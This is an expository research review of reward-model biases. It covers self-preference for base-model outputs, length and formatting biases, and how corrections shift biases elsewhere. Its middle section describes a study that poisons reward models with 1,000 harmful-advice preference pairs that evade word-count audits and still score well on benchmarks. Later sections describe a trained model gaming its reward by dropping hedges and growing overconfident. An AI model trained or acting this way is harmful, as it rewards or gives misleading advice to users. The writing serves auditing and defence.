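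Reward models built on Qwen ranked Qwen's responses higher than other reward models did. The researchers found the same pattern for Llama and for Tulu, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when they separated the reward models by training data.

This was a text audit, but it required knowing who wrote each response. Some datasets, including PRISM, record the author, so an auditor can compare how two reward models score the same author's responses. Without that record, the auditor can measure how probable a response is under a particular language model, as Fein and colleagues did. They doubted that a linear correction to the activations could remove the bias.

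A reward model's base model also matters in training, and benchmark scores can fail to reflect this. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests, against 17 reward models. The stronger Tulu-based reward models raised this average to about 60 when they had been trained on the same kind of prompts. Reward models built on Llama's own instruction-tuned version scored higher on RewardBench 2 but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. The researchers did not test whether a preference for familiar text explains the difference.

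### The six biases compared

| Bias | State in 2025–26 | What a text audit needs | What an internal method adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Varies by task; some newer models penalize padding | Word counts, with separate estimates by task | A way to remove much of the bias |
| Formatting | Common, but the favoured patterns differ between models | Counts of bold markers, list items and similar patterns | A way to reduce the bias without editing the text |
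| Overconfidence | Present in all five models that Fein and colleagues tested | Hedges, boosters, stated percentages and known answers | A more selective penalty on hedging |
| Agreement with the user | Persists in preference data and reward models | The prompt, a label for agreement and a check on the user's claim | Mixed results; may remove justified agreement |
| Invented detail | Found in a leading reward model | A fact check | Little without the same fact check |
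| Base model's outputs | Slight but consistent | The author of each response, and other reward models for comparison | Probably no simple correction |

The expected pattern mostly holds. Overconfidence falls in between, because the text shows hedges but not whether they are accurate. Most of what the counts miss is information from outside the response. An auditor also needs this information to sort the examples before fitting a probe.

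### Harmful advice with a balanced surface

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, gave reward models a dangerous bias using training data in which counting words would reveal very little. They retrained two Skywork reward models on 1,000 preference pairs from a single subject, either medicine or finance, and always marked the harmful response as chosen.

In one pair of responses, the user has credit card debt at 22% interest and a new employer that will match retirement contributions. The harmful response advises putting off the contributions, claiming that a month's interest costs more than the match would give in a year. This claim is wrong by roughly a factor of ten, but the response is calm and fluent. The harmful medical responses averaged 221 tokens and 5.76 hedges, compared with 235 tokens and 5.85 hedges for the sound ones. The harmful and sound financial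 responses were also similar in length and hedging.

The researchers then tested the models on 799 new pairs, written by a different language model and covering eight subjects. Before retraining, neither reward model ever preferred the harmful response. The Llama-based model preferred it in 87.6% of pairs after retraining on medicine and 97.6% after retraining on finance. The change extended to home safety, law and other subjects absent from the training data. When narrow harmful training affects behavior in other areas, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

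The retrained models still scored fairly well on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. The Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8% to about 79%, still higher than the original Qwen-based model's 77.9%. Its safety score fell further, from 96.3% to 85.3% after medical training and 89.8% after financial training.

To see what had changed inside, Puri and Prakash measured the angles between the final activations of different responses. They also measured the angle between each response's activations, h, and the weights, w, that turn them into the score w · h. The score is positive when this angle is below 90°, and smaller angles give higher scores. As a control, they also retrained a model to prefer the more polite of two sound medical answers. The table shows the results for the Llama-based model.

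| Training | Angle with w, sound advice | Angle with w, harmful advice | Average score, sound minus harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.9° | 92.8° | 37.1 |
| Politeness | 89.9° | 91.1° | 3.0 |
| Harmful medical advice | 90.0° | 89.0° | −2.6 |
| Harmful financial advice | 90.3° | 88.9° | −3.6 |

All three kinds of retraining reduced the angle between the activations for sound and harmful responses from 27.6° to about 4°, and the gap between their scores shrank accordingly. Only the harmful training made the model score harmful responses above sound ones, and a difference of a little over one degree was enough for this. Most of the narrowing had happened by step 10 of 63, when the model still preferred sound advice in more than 90% of pairs.

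Counting words and hedges in the training data would have revealed almost nothing, since the chosen responses were only slightly shorter. The same counts could have been misleading when applied to the retrained reward model. The harmful responses in the test pairs contained more hedges on average than the sound ones (3.40 compared with 2.63), so a regression might have suggested that the model had begun to reward hedging.

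The counts did help with the control model. The politer responses in its training data were longer and contained 37% more hedges than the others. After training, the correlation between the difference in hedges and the difference in score rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Puri and Prakash suggest this may explain why the control model preferred the harmful response in 9.5% of pairs.

A text audit with the right label would have caught the bias easily. The main result comes from comparing the scores of responses labelled harmful with those labelled sound, which requires no access to activations. But the auditor would have had to think to test everyday advice and know which advice was harmful.

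The activations show how the change developed, but they would have been a poor warning of it. Compression also occurred after the harmless politeness training, and the reversed angles add little information beyond the scores, because the model calculates its scores from those angles. Puri and Prakash studied reward models from only one developer and did not train a language model against the corrupted ones, so the effect on a chatbot is unknown.

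### Two length corrections on the same reward models

*Reward Bias Substitution* gives further results comparing Huang and colleagues' text-based correction for length with Fein and colleagues' probe on the same five reward models and the same responses. These results compare remedies rather than audits. Among responses to the same prompt, the text-based correction left the four newer reward models favouring shorter responses to general requests and longer solutions to mathematics problems.

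The text-based correction did clear harm in one case. The AllenAI model picked a correct solution from 64 candidates for 71.5% of mathematics problems without correction, 67.9% with the text-based correction and 71.3% with the probe. On general requests, the probe hurt this model more. In 46.2% of comparisons, a judge preferred the choices made with the probe to those of the uncorrected model, compared with 48.7% for the text-based correction. For the other four reward models, the probe's choices won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons.

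Neither this comparison nor the work on harmful advice tested whether a broad list of text features would identify the same biases as a set of probes. Testing this would require running both audits on one reward model with planted biases.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

*Reward Bias Substitution* mainly argues that removing a feature from the reward does not remove the pressure to raise the score. Features such as length, confidence and agreement are correlated, so a correction to one can change the others. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They repeated each version four times.

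| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated in its answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. But the model became less accurate on open questions and expressed more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty had left both almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift. The proposed explanation is that hedges add length and reward models already penalize them, so a language model can raise its reward in two ways by dropping them. How often the model gave in when a user questioned its answer did not change significantly.

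The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Stated confidence rose by only four points, while accuracy fell by fifteen. The confidence interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty was 29% to 52%. The researchers did not count hedges or measure whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty. Something else, such as less reasoning before the answer, may have caused part of the drop in accuracy. They tested only one language model with one reward model.

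The paper's mathematics shows why an audit of the reward model might not reveal this. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of length, confidence and quality, and these vary along bell curves in the starting language model's responses, each with a standard deviation of one. Training with penalty setting τ then shifts the average of each feature by

shift in feature j = (1/τ) × Σ (correlation of j with k) × (weight of k)

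where the sum runs over all three features, including j itself. If an auditor removes a weight of a from length, average length falls by a/τ. Any feature that has a correlation of ρ with length changes by −ρa/τ.

In an invented example, a and τ are both 0.5. Length correlates at −0.6 with confidence, because hedged answers are longer, and at 0.4 with quality. Removing the reward for length then lowers length by one standard deviation, raises confidence by 0.6 and lowers quality by 0.4. The reward's weights on confidence and quality have not changed, so an auditor who compared the coefficients before and after would see only that the length bias had disappeared.

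These correlations depend on the language model being trained, so the same corrected reward model could be harmless with one language model and harmful with another. The paper proves more generally that no score calculated on a fixed set of audit texts can always distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or lowers quality, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every text.

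Auditors therefore need to examine the responses a language model produces when optimized for the reward, before and after the correction, and measure many features in them at once. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, and repeating the test with two starting models. Auditors can sometimes skip full training by having the reward model pick the best of several responses and comparing its picks.

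Researchers reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show that the bias had gone rather than moved to another feature. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve reported an improvement but did not track enough other features, and the remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a language model's responses. NCSOFT's model preferred lists more strongly after retraining, which might be a case of substitution, although nobody has shown that correcting the other biases caused it.

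Text features suit this task because an auditor can compute dozens of them on every new batch of responses with very little compute. Probes in the reward model could miss the shift, as the coefficients do in the example, because the change is in what the language model writes. But even a long list of text features can rule out a shift only in the features it contains.
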